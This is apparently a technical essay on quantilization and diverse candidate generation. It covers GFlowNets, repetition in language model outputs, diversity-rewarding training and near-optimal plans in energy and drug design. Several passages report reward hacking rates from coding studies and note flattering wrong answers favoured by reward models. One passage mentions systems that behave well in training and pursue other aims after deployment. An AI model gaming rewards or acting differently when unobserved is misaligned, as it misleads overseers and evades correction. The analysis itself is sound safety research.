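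One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that maximize a score, not safer than the model they sample from. In the commenter's view, they make sense when the training distribution is safe and modest filtering is enough. The commenter considered the trade-off between filtering and safety fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution is itself unsafe. The formula (k + tC)/q supports this view when t or k is large, because the limit is at least k + tC for any q between 0 and 1.

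The same commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered answers, so that the many draws and the filtering are needed only once. But the second model is another imperfect imitation. If its total variation distance from the quantilizer is s, the limit on hidden cost becomes (k + tC)/q + sC. With C = 1,000,000, an s of 0.001 raises the limit by 1,000 points.

Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper bound, and Jermyn agreed, doubting that useful bounds exist. The objection is correct for an imitation of a trusted source, because the limit then depends on the maximum cost C and is worthless if C is unbounded. It doesn't apply to Taylor's theorem itself, which requires only that the base's average cost be finite.

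A third suggestion was to raise the standard for good work gradually. The developer adds the model's own outputs and their scores to its training data, and keeps asking for answers that are merely good compared with those seen so far. Jermyn thought this somewhat better than asking outright for superhuman work, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a very dangerous model. If each round trains the model on the better half of its previous answers, it can also double the probability of a harmful answer. Ten rounds can therefore make that answer 1,024 times as likely as at the start, even with perfect imitation in every round.

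### When the base has been trained on rewards

Most language models that people use learn first from human text and then through reinforcement learning, so they no longer purely imitate people. A quantilizer that samples from such a model uses the model's behaviour after reinforcement learning as its baseline. If that training has made an exploit common, the quantilizer treats the exploit as normal behaviour.

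*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how large the change can be. The team trained models in an environment where they could earn reward by exploiting flaws in the task, known as *reward hacking*, and then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3 percent after a first stage of training on examples to 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

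If each hack counts as a hidden cost of 1, a 0.1-quantilizer based on the original Qwen2.5 model would return a hack at most 30 percent of the time. With the retrained model as its base, the limit is above 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. Raising q to 0.5 only lowers that limit to 76 percent. These are small models in an environment built to study hacking, so reward training may not usually raise a base's hack rate this much.

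Going back to the model from before reward training isn't necessarily safer. Suppose that model gives a good answer once in 200 draws, while the retrained model does so half the time. Selecting the good answers takes q = 0.005 with the original model and q = 0.5 with the retrained one, so the limit is 200 times the original model's hidden cost or twice the retrained model's. The retrained model has the lower limit unless training raised its hidden cost more than a hundredfold.

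Using the same reward model for training and for selection is riskier. Suppose a reward model ranks a certain kind of flattering but wrong answer highest. If 1 percent of the original model's answers are of this kind, a 0.1-quantilizer returns them 10 percent of the time. If training against that reward model has raised their share to 20 percent, they fill the top tenth, so the quantilizer returns nothing else. A second reward model would help only if it didn't share the error.

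Hidden cost also varies with the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found reward hacking far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. Suppose an agent hacked 1 percent of the clear problems and half of the ambiguous ones. Its average over all 154 would be about 4 percent, which puts the limit on a 0.25-quantilizer's hacking rate at 16 percent. But on an ambiguous problem, the same quantilizer could return a hack every time. The limit holds for each request separately, so an average over requests can hide those for which the limit gives no protection.

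*EvilGenie* found no significant trend in hacking over time. Models that solved more problems tended to hack less, but the paper can't rule out that hacking moves to harder problems as models improve. A hidden cost measured on older tasks may therefore underestimate the cost on the tasks people give a newer model.

All such measurements are valid only if a model answers test requests and real ones the same way. Demski and Garrabrant describe systems that behave as intended during training and pursue other aims after deployment. With such a system, even a very large labelled sample would give the wrong k, and quantilizing would multiply an unmeasured cost.

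## Whether a neural model can supply answers that really differ

A candidate set protects against a wrong score only if its members differ in ways that matter to the person choosing. In a planning model, a solver can force them to differ because every plan is a list of decisions the solver can change one by one. An essay doesn't come with such a list, and a neural network that has learned from rewards tends to give the same few answers. Researchers have tried to counter this by changing how the network learns, what prompt it receives and which of its outputs the system keeps.

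### GFlowNets

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a generator for a high average score, and the surest way to get one is to produce the best-scoring object every time. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, proposed a different aim. Their generator should produce each object x with probability

P(x) = R(x) / Z,

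where R(x) is the object's score, which must be positive, and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible objects. An object that scores half as much as the best one then appears half as often, instead of never. They called a network trained this way a *GFlowNet*, short for generative flow network.

A generator that builds objects step by step can reach the same object by several routes, which can bias how often each object appears. Take a toy molecule made of two blocks, each of type a or b, whose order doesn't matter. The three possible molecules are aa, ab and bb, with scores of 5, 2 and 3, so sampling in proportion to score should return them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. A method that treats every route as a separate object counts ab twice, because the generator can start with either block, and so returns them 42, 33 and 25 percent of the time. The bias grows quickly with size. Ten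 different blocks that can be added in any order allow 3,628,800 routes, so large molecules would appear far more often than small ones, almost regardless of their scores.

A GFlowNet avoids this by treating scores as amounts of water in a network of pipes. Every partly built object is a junction, every possible next step is a pipe, and each finished object drains an amount equal to its score. The *flow condition* requires the flow into each junction to equal the flow out of it. The generator then chooses each step in proportion to the flow through its pipe. One set of flows that meets the condition in the toy example is:

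| Step | Flow | Probability of taking the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a | 6 | 6/10 |
| Start with b | 4 | 4/10 |
| From a to aa | 5 | 5/6 |
| From a to ab | 1 | 1/6 |
| From b to ab | 1 | 1/4 |
| From b to bb | 3 | 3/4 |

Molecule aa appears with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, and bb with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3. The two routes to ab contribute 0.1 each, which gives the correct 0.2. These probabilities don't depend on how ab's flow divides between its routes. If 1.5 of its 2 units came through a, the first two flows would be 6.5 and 3.5, but the probabilities would be the same.

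The general proof works forward from the start, which the generator visits with probability 1. If the generator reaches each earlier junction with probability equal to that junction's flow divided by Z, it enters each pipe leaving those junctions with probability equal to the pipe's flow divided by Z. Adding these probabilities for the pipes that lead into the next junction gives that junction's flow divided by Z. Repeating this step shows that the generator produces each finished object with probability equal to its score divided by Z, because a finished object's flow is its score.

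In real problems, a neural network has to estimate the flows. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow at the junctions the generator visits. The logarithms keep the very large flows near the start from outweighing the very small ones near the finished objects. Sampling is exactly proportional to R only if training removes the mismatch everywhere. To favour high scores more strongly, a designer can replace R with R^β. With β = 4, the percentages in the toy example become 87, 2 and 11.

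### Variety as protection against a wrong score

Bengio and colleagues had drug discovery in mind, where each measurement stands in for a more expensive one. A docking program's estimate of how well a small molecule binds to a protein stands in for a test on cells, which stands in for a clinical trial. They argue that variety is particularly important when the cheap measurement is uncertain. A batch of near-copies is likely to pass or fail the next test together.

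In the main experiment, the GFlowNet assembled molecules from building blocks, with up to 10^16 possible states. A proxy model scored the molecules by predicting docking results. It had been trained on 300,000 molecules, only 233 of which scored above 8 on a scale that ran mostly from 0 to 10. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules that scored above 8, and all but 39 were new. Its thousand best molecules had an average structural similarity of 0.44, where 1 means that two molecules have the same features, compared with 0.62 for a standard reinforcement learning method and 0.59 for MARS, a search that changes molecules by small random steps. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 different core structures among molecules scoring above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

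A second experiment came closer to testing the claim about imperfect proxies. The proxy started with only 2,000 molecules. In each round the generator proposed 200 more, the docking program scored them, and the proxy learned from the results. The GFlowNet consistently found molecules with better docking scores than MARS did. So variety seems to help against errors in the proxy that docking can expose. Nobody tested the molecules on cells, so the experiment can't show whether variety helps against errors in docking itself.

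Unlike quantilization, proportional sampling depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose 999 plans score 10 and an exploit scores 10,000. A GFlowNet returns the exploit about half the time with β = 1 and almost always with β = 4. If all 1,000 plans are equally likely under the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer returns the exploit 1 percent of the time. Proportional sampling can also rarely return good objects when mediocre ones far outnumber them. If ten objects score 100 and a million score 1, the good ones make up 0.1 percent of the output with β = 1 and 99.9 percent with β = 4.

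Limiting the scores does bound how much more likely any object can become than in a uniform draw from all possible objects. If the scores run from 0 to 100 and average 50, no object becomes more than twice as likely. But most possible texts are gibberish, and nobody has reason to trust a uniform draw from all possible molecules either. A designer who has a trusted base distribution can build it into R(x) by setting R(x) to the base probability times e^(λ × score). A perfectly trained GFlowNet then samples from the same distribution that language model developers aim for when they use a KL penalty.

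Later work has extended the method to other kinds of object. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) uses it to produce varied images. One reason it gives is that a trained GFlowNet can jump between distant high-scoring regions, while a random walk would have to move between them step by step.

### How much language models repeat themselves

The simplest way to get varied answers from a language model is to ask it the same question several times. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names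 didn't count. They also computed a utility score from 0 to 10, based on the quality of each answer, with no credit for repeats and less weight on later answers.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

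These models date from 2024. Within a family, the larger models tended to give more repetitive answers. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many were poor, so its utility was low. For 100 of the prompts, the researchers also wrote eight answers themselves, which varied more than most models' answers even though the writers all came from one institution.

Drawing from several models may not provide answers that really differ, because different models produce similar answers too, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times and compared the answers by their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two unrelated texts typically have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, and identical ones have a similarity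 of 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good but different answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this on answers from the original study. Pairs that responded to the same request with really different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from answering the same question in the same style. Some repetition remains, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

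Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, and in 85.1 percent of those that offered only one metaphor. At the latter rate, every answer would use a river in one in five random sets of ten single-metaphor answers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so answers to other requests may vary more.

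They point out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be. When they tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. But the comparison with people matters little for a selector, because ten river metaphors offer no real choice even if ten poets would have written the same.

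### Why training narrows the answers

One cause of lost variety is the goal of reinforcement learning. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, note that if two answers have the same score, a generator gets the same reward by always giving one of them. A KL penalty discourages this, but a weak penalty still allows a large loss of variety, and a strong one keeps the model close to its less useful starting point.

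The human judgments may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of answers to which raters had given equal marks for correctness. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where typical means more probable under a language model trained only on ordinary text. If a reward model learns this preference, its score is roughly the answer's real merit plus α × log(base probability). The best rule under a KL penalty then gives each answer a probability proportional to

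(base probability)^(1 + αλ) × e^(λ × merit),

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty, as before. Suppose three jokes are equally good and have base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. With αλ = 2, their probabilities become 78, 17 and 5 percent. Even a perfect reward model of these raters would narrow the output in this way.

A model's habits can come from surprisingly specific data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites a finding that, after preference training, a model's repeated answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Some of that agreement is harmless, since a factual question may have only one right answer.

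### Drawing, filtering and asking for a list

A system can draw many answers, discard those with low scores and keep the ones farthest apart. But filtering can't supply an idea that never came up. Suppose one idea accounts for 90 percent of a model's answers and ten others account for 1 percent each. It takes 299 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular rare idea, and about 525 to have the same chance of seeing all ten. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities, makes rare ideas more frequent but also lets in more bad answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues tried it on made-up character descriptions, quality fell sharply.

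Asking for several answers in one request takes less computation, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Verbalized Sampling also involves asking for a probability with each answer. A typical prompt is for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and one version limits the answers to those with a probability below 0.10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces something closer to the range of jokes in the original training text. By an automatic measure, the method made creative writing answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. It recovered about two-thirds of the variety that the model had before preference training.

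Verbalized Sampling may get most of its diversity from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities, at least on simple questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, using questions with many correct ones. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers with the simple prompt and 87.2 percent when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

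Asking for a list weakens the earlier limit on hidden cost for a sampled candidate set. That limit assumes that every candidate is drawn from the base distribution, and the fifth joke on a list is not drawn from the distribution of single jokes. A designer can redefine the base distribution as the distribution of answers picked at random from a list, but then has to measure the hidden cost of listed answers. The problem matters more when the prompt asks for improbable answers, because a trusted base distribution limits harm by keeping harmful answers improbable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report no loss of accuracy or safety in their tests, though ordinary tests are too small to rule out rare disasters.

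### Rewarding quality and difference together

Developers can also train a model to give varied answers in the first place. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Usually the preferred answer is the one with the highest proxy score. Lanchantin and colleagues changed how the pairs arise, in a method they call DivPO:

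1. Draw many answers to a prompt and score them.
2. Put the answers near the top score in one group and those near the bottom score in another.
3. From the top group, take the answer that is most unusual compared with the rest. This becomes the preferred answer.
4. From the bottom group, take the most ordinary answer. This becomes the rejected one.

The top group is a near-optimal set of answers that score within a certain margin of the highest score. That margin is a percentage of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so one answer with far too high a score can widen the gap until no other answer qualifies. The designer chooses how to measure unusualness, such as by low probability under the model, rare words or another language model's assessment.

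Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they asked the original model for random people, it named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. DivPO produced up to 45.6 percent more variety in names, cities and occupations than ordinary DPO at similar or better quality, and 74.6 percent more in a story task. Its drawback as a hedge is that it is designed to make rare, high-scoring answers more common, and some of them may be rare because careful people avoid them.

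Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put difference directly into the reward. In their method, Darling, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A classifier judges which ones mean the same, and each answer receives

score × share of the other answers that differ from it.

They compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards score alone, and with DivPO. For the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

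| Training | Different answers out of 10 | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate in AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4o prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Training with Darling kept the original variety of answers and improved their quality more than training on the score alone. Li and colleagues suggest that varied answers let the model explore more during training and so find better ones.

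The formula could also make an exploit less rewarding. Suppose seven of the eight answers use the same trick and score 100. Each differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward falls to about 14, while an ordinary answer that scores 60 keeps its full 60. This works only if the classifier judges answers that use the trick to be alike, whatever form the trick takes. Li and colleagues didn't test for hidden harm. They counted different answers with NoveltyBench, whose classifier learned from the same labelled pairs as theirs, so some of the measured variety may come from answers that both classifiers wrongly treat as different.

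Newer methods let the user control variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit mode tokens, markers that each prompt a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that a control in the sampling process can produce several kinds of correct answer. A system could then request each kind in turn instead of relying on chance.

### Asking a model to choose at random

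It would be a mistake to leave quantilization to the language model by showing it the ten best answers and asking it to pick one at random. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show why in *Sample What You Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, and it gave heads a probability of 0.678. For five of six families of distributions, the model could correctly state the family and its parameters, but its draws were far from matching them.

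The error was in the model's probabilities, so changing how the software drew from them helped only a little. Even a temperature tuned for each distribution using the right answer removed only 19 percent of the error on unfamiliar distributions. Larger models without special training did no better. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same problem and tests a range of corrective prompts. In one, the model was told that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs, far from the target.

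Arabi and colleagues did reduce the error by training. The model answers the same request 64 times, and each answer earns

2 × (target probability − share of the other 63 answers that are the same).

If 44 of the 64 flips of the biased coin are heads, each head gets a reward of −1.36 and each tail gets 1.39, so training makes heads rarer. After training on other distributions as well, the model's probability of heads fell to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. On families of distributions not seen in training, the error fell by 36 percent. Supervised training produced a slightly smaller improvement and a large loss of general ability.

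For quantilization, the size of the error matters. An option that should come up 0.5 percent of the time but comes up 67.8 percent of the time is 136 times too common, and the limit on its hidden harm weakens by the same factor. An ordinary random number generator avoids the problem once the system has a list of answers to choose from. It can't help with a request for "a random essay", because the possible essays aren't on a list. The base distribution is then the distribution of essays the model actually writes, not the one the prompt describes.

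A designer also should not use a model's stated probabilities as base probabilities. In the tests by Arabi and colleagues, Verbalized Sampling's lists had a median total variation of 0.71 from the target, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had a better result with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its stated probabilities for naming each US state, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of text. But a model that states familiar frequencies well may still be wrong about its own behaviour.

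Models also sometimes spread their answers too widely. The biased coin produced a rare outcome far too often, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats excessive spread as a problem alongside repetition. For a quantilizer, excessive spread can be worse than repetition, because it may add answers that trusted people would never give.

### What the distance measures miss

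All methods that filter or train for different answers need a way to measure how different the answers are. The covering guarantee also needs this measure. Under that guarantee, a perfect selector loses at most L × d points if every near-optimal answer is within a distance d of some candidate and true value changes by at most L points per unit of distance.

Word counts are a poor measure of whether answers really differ. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on the score alone cut the number of different answers from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 percent. The model was rewording the same few answers. A word-based distance treats these paraphrases as very different, so they fill a short candidate list and leave no room for other ideas.

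Embeddings are better at recognizing paraphrases, but they also rate some different ideas as similar. A filter that discards any answer with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one would discard one answer from 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. If one answer in such a pair was good and the other harmful, they would be a small distance apart but differ greatly in true value. The assumption about L would then fail, unless L was so large that the guarantee was worthless.

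A generator can also increase the measured spread of its answers without offering much new. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling images. They measured the spread of the answers' embeddings by *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary. The poet prompt raised the effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. The effective number of ideas, which gives more weight to common ideas than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

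The most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the share of answers that it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, and some of those may contain new ideas that the labels missed. In any case, a candidate set can look well spread out by its embeddings and still miss many ideas. Training a generator to maximize embedding distance means optimizing a second proxy, which can go wrong in the same way as the reward model's score.

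A classifier trained on people's judgments comes closest to what a selector needs. The one in NoveltyBench agreed with human labels on 79 percent of 100 test pairs. It adds each new answer to an existing group if the answer matches a random member of that group, and otherwise starts a new group. Its mistakes can't be spread evenly across all pairs. If it made random mistakes on 21 percent of them, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.1 groups on average and ten completely different ones about 5.4, but some models scored below 2.1 and others above 5.4. Still, a count of three different answers is only a rough estimate.

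The classifier also judges what an average user would find worth seeing. Two investment plans may look equivalent to most people even though one breaks a law. A selector who knows the law would see a large difference, but the filter would already have removed one plan, perhaps the legal one.

Finally, pushing for different answers can undermine the guarantee's assumption that every score is within h points of the true value. Reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, so a generator that produces more varied answers finds more with large scoring errors. Widening the margin to allow for these errors lets more bad answers into the near-optimal set.

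### Why sampling cannot show that the set is complete

The covering guarantee also requires every near-optimal answer to be close to at least one candidate. An exact solver can prove this, but sampling can't, because a long run of repeated answers could mean either that there are no other good answers or that the model rarely writes them.

Researchers who know all the correct answers in advance can tell whether a model has found them all or is just finding few new ones. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, GPT-4o had covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers after 100 attempts and 94.1 percent after 1,000. The last 900 attempts added only 1.3 percentage points, although nearly 6 percent were still missing. Someone without the answer key might have concluded from so few new answers that the list was complete.

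Sampling does limit the total probability of the missing answers. If 1,000 fresh draws contain no unlisted kind of answer, all the unlisted kinds together very probably make up less than 0.3 percent of the output, by the same calculation as for disasters. But that 0.3 percent could include any number of kinds, including the best one. An answer with a probability of one in a million would be absent from 1,000 draws 99.9 percent of the time.

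A probabilistic version of the guarantee is possible. Suppose that the answers within distance r of the truly best one have a combined probability of m. Then n draws include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − m)^n,

which is 95 percent for m = 0.01 and n = 299. If every high-scoring draw is within d of some candidate, a perfect selector loses at most L × (r + d) points. With L = 2, d = 3 and r = 1, that is 8 points instead of 6. The margin in score also has to grow by L × r, from 10 points to 12 in the earlier example, because the nearby answer may score slightly lower than the best one.

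Nobody knows m. If no answer like the best one came up, the samples contain no sign that such answers exist. Changing the prompt or using another model may reveal some of them, but m is unknown for the new source too. The covering guarantee has to account for the best answer, however rarely the model would write it. Quantilization is less exposed to this problem because its guarantee limits average harm, to which very improbable answers usually contribute little.

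## Whether the better answer is in the near-optimal set

A varied candidate set may still contain nothing better than the answer with the highest proxy score. A better answer may score too low to be included, or every answer in the set may have the same fault. Energy planners, drug designers and robotics researchers have worked with high-scoring alternatives, and some have checked them against history, a second model or a changed environment.

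### Separate and shared errors

Suppose a reward model's favourite answer has a 60 percent chance of failing in use, and so does every other answer in the near-optimal set. If the answers fail independently, ten of them almost certainly include a good one. But suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance of a flaw that ruins every high-scoring answer at once, and that without it each answer fails independently 20 percent of the time. Each answer still has a 60 percent chance of failing, but a larger set barely helps:

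| Answers in the set | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if they may have a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 50.0% |

A reward model error is *separate* if it affects only some candidates, and *shared* if it affects every high-scoring one. A near-optimal set can include candidates that a separate error doesn't affect, but a shared error affects all of them.

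Unlike an error that is the same for every possible answer, a shared error raises only the answers with the flaw and leaves sound ones below the cutoff. If the flaw adds 30 points and the margin is 10, the near-optimal set may contain only flawed answers. (The errors that members of an ensemble share are another matter, since there several reward models misjudge the same answer.)

### Energy plans close to the least cost

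In energy planning, a program searches for the cheapest way to supply a country with power, so the proxy is again cost. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, reviews the first studies that applied methods like Hop-Skip-Jump to such programs. All found that a small increase in total cost allowed very different energy systems. In a model of vehicle fleets that counted both cost and carbon emissions, allowing 0.5 percent more of either gave more varied fleets than allowing only the best trade-offs.

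Sinha, Blackhurst and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*. They compare the cheapest route to net-zero emissions in the United States with two alternatives that cost nearly the same. One has lower emissions from electricity and relies more on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The other uses more electricity and captures more carbon dioxide where it is produced. They chose these two to represent groups of similar plans, but warn that the groups can be misleading unless the search covers the near-optimal set thoroughly.

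Such studies show that near-optimal plans differ, but not that any of them is better than the cheapest plan. To show that, someone has to judge the plans by a standard that the model lacks. Le Blansch, in *Generating Evenly Distributed Near-Optimal Investment Alternatives for Large-Scale Power Systems*, expects alternatives to help people discover which unmodelled goals matter to them, such as public acceptance or fairness between countries. This is plausible, but a model of the power system can't test it because it is a claim about people.

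### The British electricity system in hindsight

Trutnevyte compared a cost-minimizing model with what happened. Her model, D-EXPANSE, covers the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 in five-year steps. She supplied the actual demand for electricity and, as far as she could find them, the actual costs, so that bad forecasts couldn't explain a difference between the model's plan and history.

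At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, the real path cost 16 percent more than the cheapest one. At 8 percent, which gives later costs less weight, it cost 12 percent more. Trutnevyte then varied the cost, demand and technology data in 500 runs for each rate. The extra cost ranged from 13 to 23 percent at the lower rate and from 9 to 17 percent at the higher one.

She used the largest gap at each rate as the margin and generated 500 near-optimal plans. Across these plans, the amounts of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imported power varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. The nine plans she chose to be as different as possible included one dominated by coal, one with a second rush to build gas plants, and several with wind power. Across all the runs, the near-optimal plans' range of costs and emissions included those of the real path.

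This is weaker support for candidate sets than it seems, because the study used the known outcome to set the margin. If the margin is at least as large as the real path's extra cost, the near-optimal set must contain that path, as long as the path satisfies the model's other constraints. The study does measure how wide the margin had to be. Earlier energy studies had allowed between 10 and 30 percent, but at the lower discount rate, a 10 percent margin would have excluded the real path in every run. Even a planner who had known the gap up to 2004 would have set the margin too low, because the gap was only about 5 percent in most runs by then.

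A sample can also span the real path without including any plan like it. For example, a mixed plan's emissions fall between those of a coal-heavy plan and a wind-heavy plan, but it resembles neither. Trutnevyte says a sampled plan would match history only by sheer luck, and she recommends using the plans to find the limits of what could happen. Her sampling method also favours extremes, and many of its plans cost exactly as much as the margin allows. Le Blansch has since designed a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and alters existing plans, to find sets that also include compromises. It gave promising results with about the same amount of computing as existing methods, though when there are many investment decisions it may still favour the edges of the near-optimal set.

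Even if a sample had contained the real path, that path was not necessarily better. Trutnevyte attributes the gap mainly to companies building gas plants instead of coal or nuclear ones. They did so partly because of deliberate policy. After privatization, the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the established generators, so it let distributors pass on the cost of power from new gas plants, despite evidence that these might be more expensive than the plants they replaced. The cost model omitted the goal of competition, which is the kind of case Brill and colleagues had in mind.

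But some of the gap came from ignorance of the future. The model's plan from 1990 accounted for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the economic crisis of 2008, so it included fewer gas plants and less capacity late in the period. The people who made the real decisions couldn't foresee either change. Only whatever part of the extra 16 percent was spent on competition is evidence that people valued something missing from the model, and the study doesn't separate that part from the part that resulted from bad luck. Many companies and officials shaped the outcome, so the study also can't treat it as one planner's choice from the set.

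A candidate set can't give the selector missing information about which candidate to choose. Some of the nine alternatives included wind power, so a planner who looked at them in 1990 would have seen that option. But the planner would also have needed a reason to pay for it, and most of the reasons that later persuaded Britain emerged after the first investments. Climate policy had barely begun in 1990, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act only in 2008.

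A new goal can also move the good plans far from the cheapest one. Li and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Investment appraisal of cost-optimal and near-optimal pathways for the UK electricity sector*, generated pathways to 2050 with and without an emissions target. Without a climate policy, the middle half of the pathways required £60 billion to £75 billion of investment in new generation. With an 80 percent cut in emissions, the range was £110 billion to £140 billion. Investment is only part of total cost, so these figures don't show how far the low-emission plans are above the least cost. They do suggest that the plans within a few percent of the least cost may all fail to meet a goal the model lacks.

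A more direct test would use the forecasts available in 1990, fix the margin in advance and let people with experience of that period choose from a short list without knowing how things turned out. One could then compare their choices with the cheapest plan on both actual cost and the other goals they cared about. Trutnevyte suggests repeating her comparison with expected costs instead of actual ones, and in other countries. *Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions* (Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte, 2025) extends retrospective modelling to European countries to study the effects of market governance, which is a different question.

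The extra cost people would accept is a little easier to find out. In Swiss interviews that Trutnevyte cites, people said they would accept 30 percent higher total costs for other benefits, such as energy independence or a cleaner environment, but what they would actually pay may differ.

### Molecules that score well with one model

Drug designers often score molecules with a model that learned from laboratory measurements. Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, warned that generators can fail in ways that the usual performance measures don't detect. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the warning's main experiment and repeat it. It works as follows:

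1. Take molecules that laboratory data label as active or inactive against a certain protein, and split them into two halves.
2. Train a scoring model on one half, and let generators search for molecules to which it gives high scores.
3. Train a second model on the same half with a different random seed, and a third model on the other half.
4. As the search proceeds, record how the second and third models score the molecules it finds.

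All three models are random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each model's score is the share of its trees that predict activity. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But as the first model's scores rose during the search, the other models' scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators had exploited peculiarities of the first model or its training data.

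Langevin and colleagues offer a different explanation. They compared the models' scores on a held-out tenth of the labelled molecules, plus close variants of them, and found that the models already disagreed. For one protein, EGFR, the molecules that the first model rated highest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on that model but below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half. A generator that just picked ordinary molecules with high scores would therefore show a similar gap. In the repeated experiment, the gap never exceeded what this initial disagreement could explain. Ordinary noise in the scores may be enough to produce the result, although they stress that they haven't ruled out exploitation.

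Noise is likely because the datasets contained between 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active. Models that fit such data equally well can rank the top molecules differently.

Errors of this kind are largely separate, which supports Bengio and colleagues' case for varied batches. But the experiment doesn't test that case, because it tracks average scores and doesn't compare a varied batch with the top scorers. The benefit of variety also depends on the next test, since another computer model that makes the same errors can't pick out the molecule that works.

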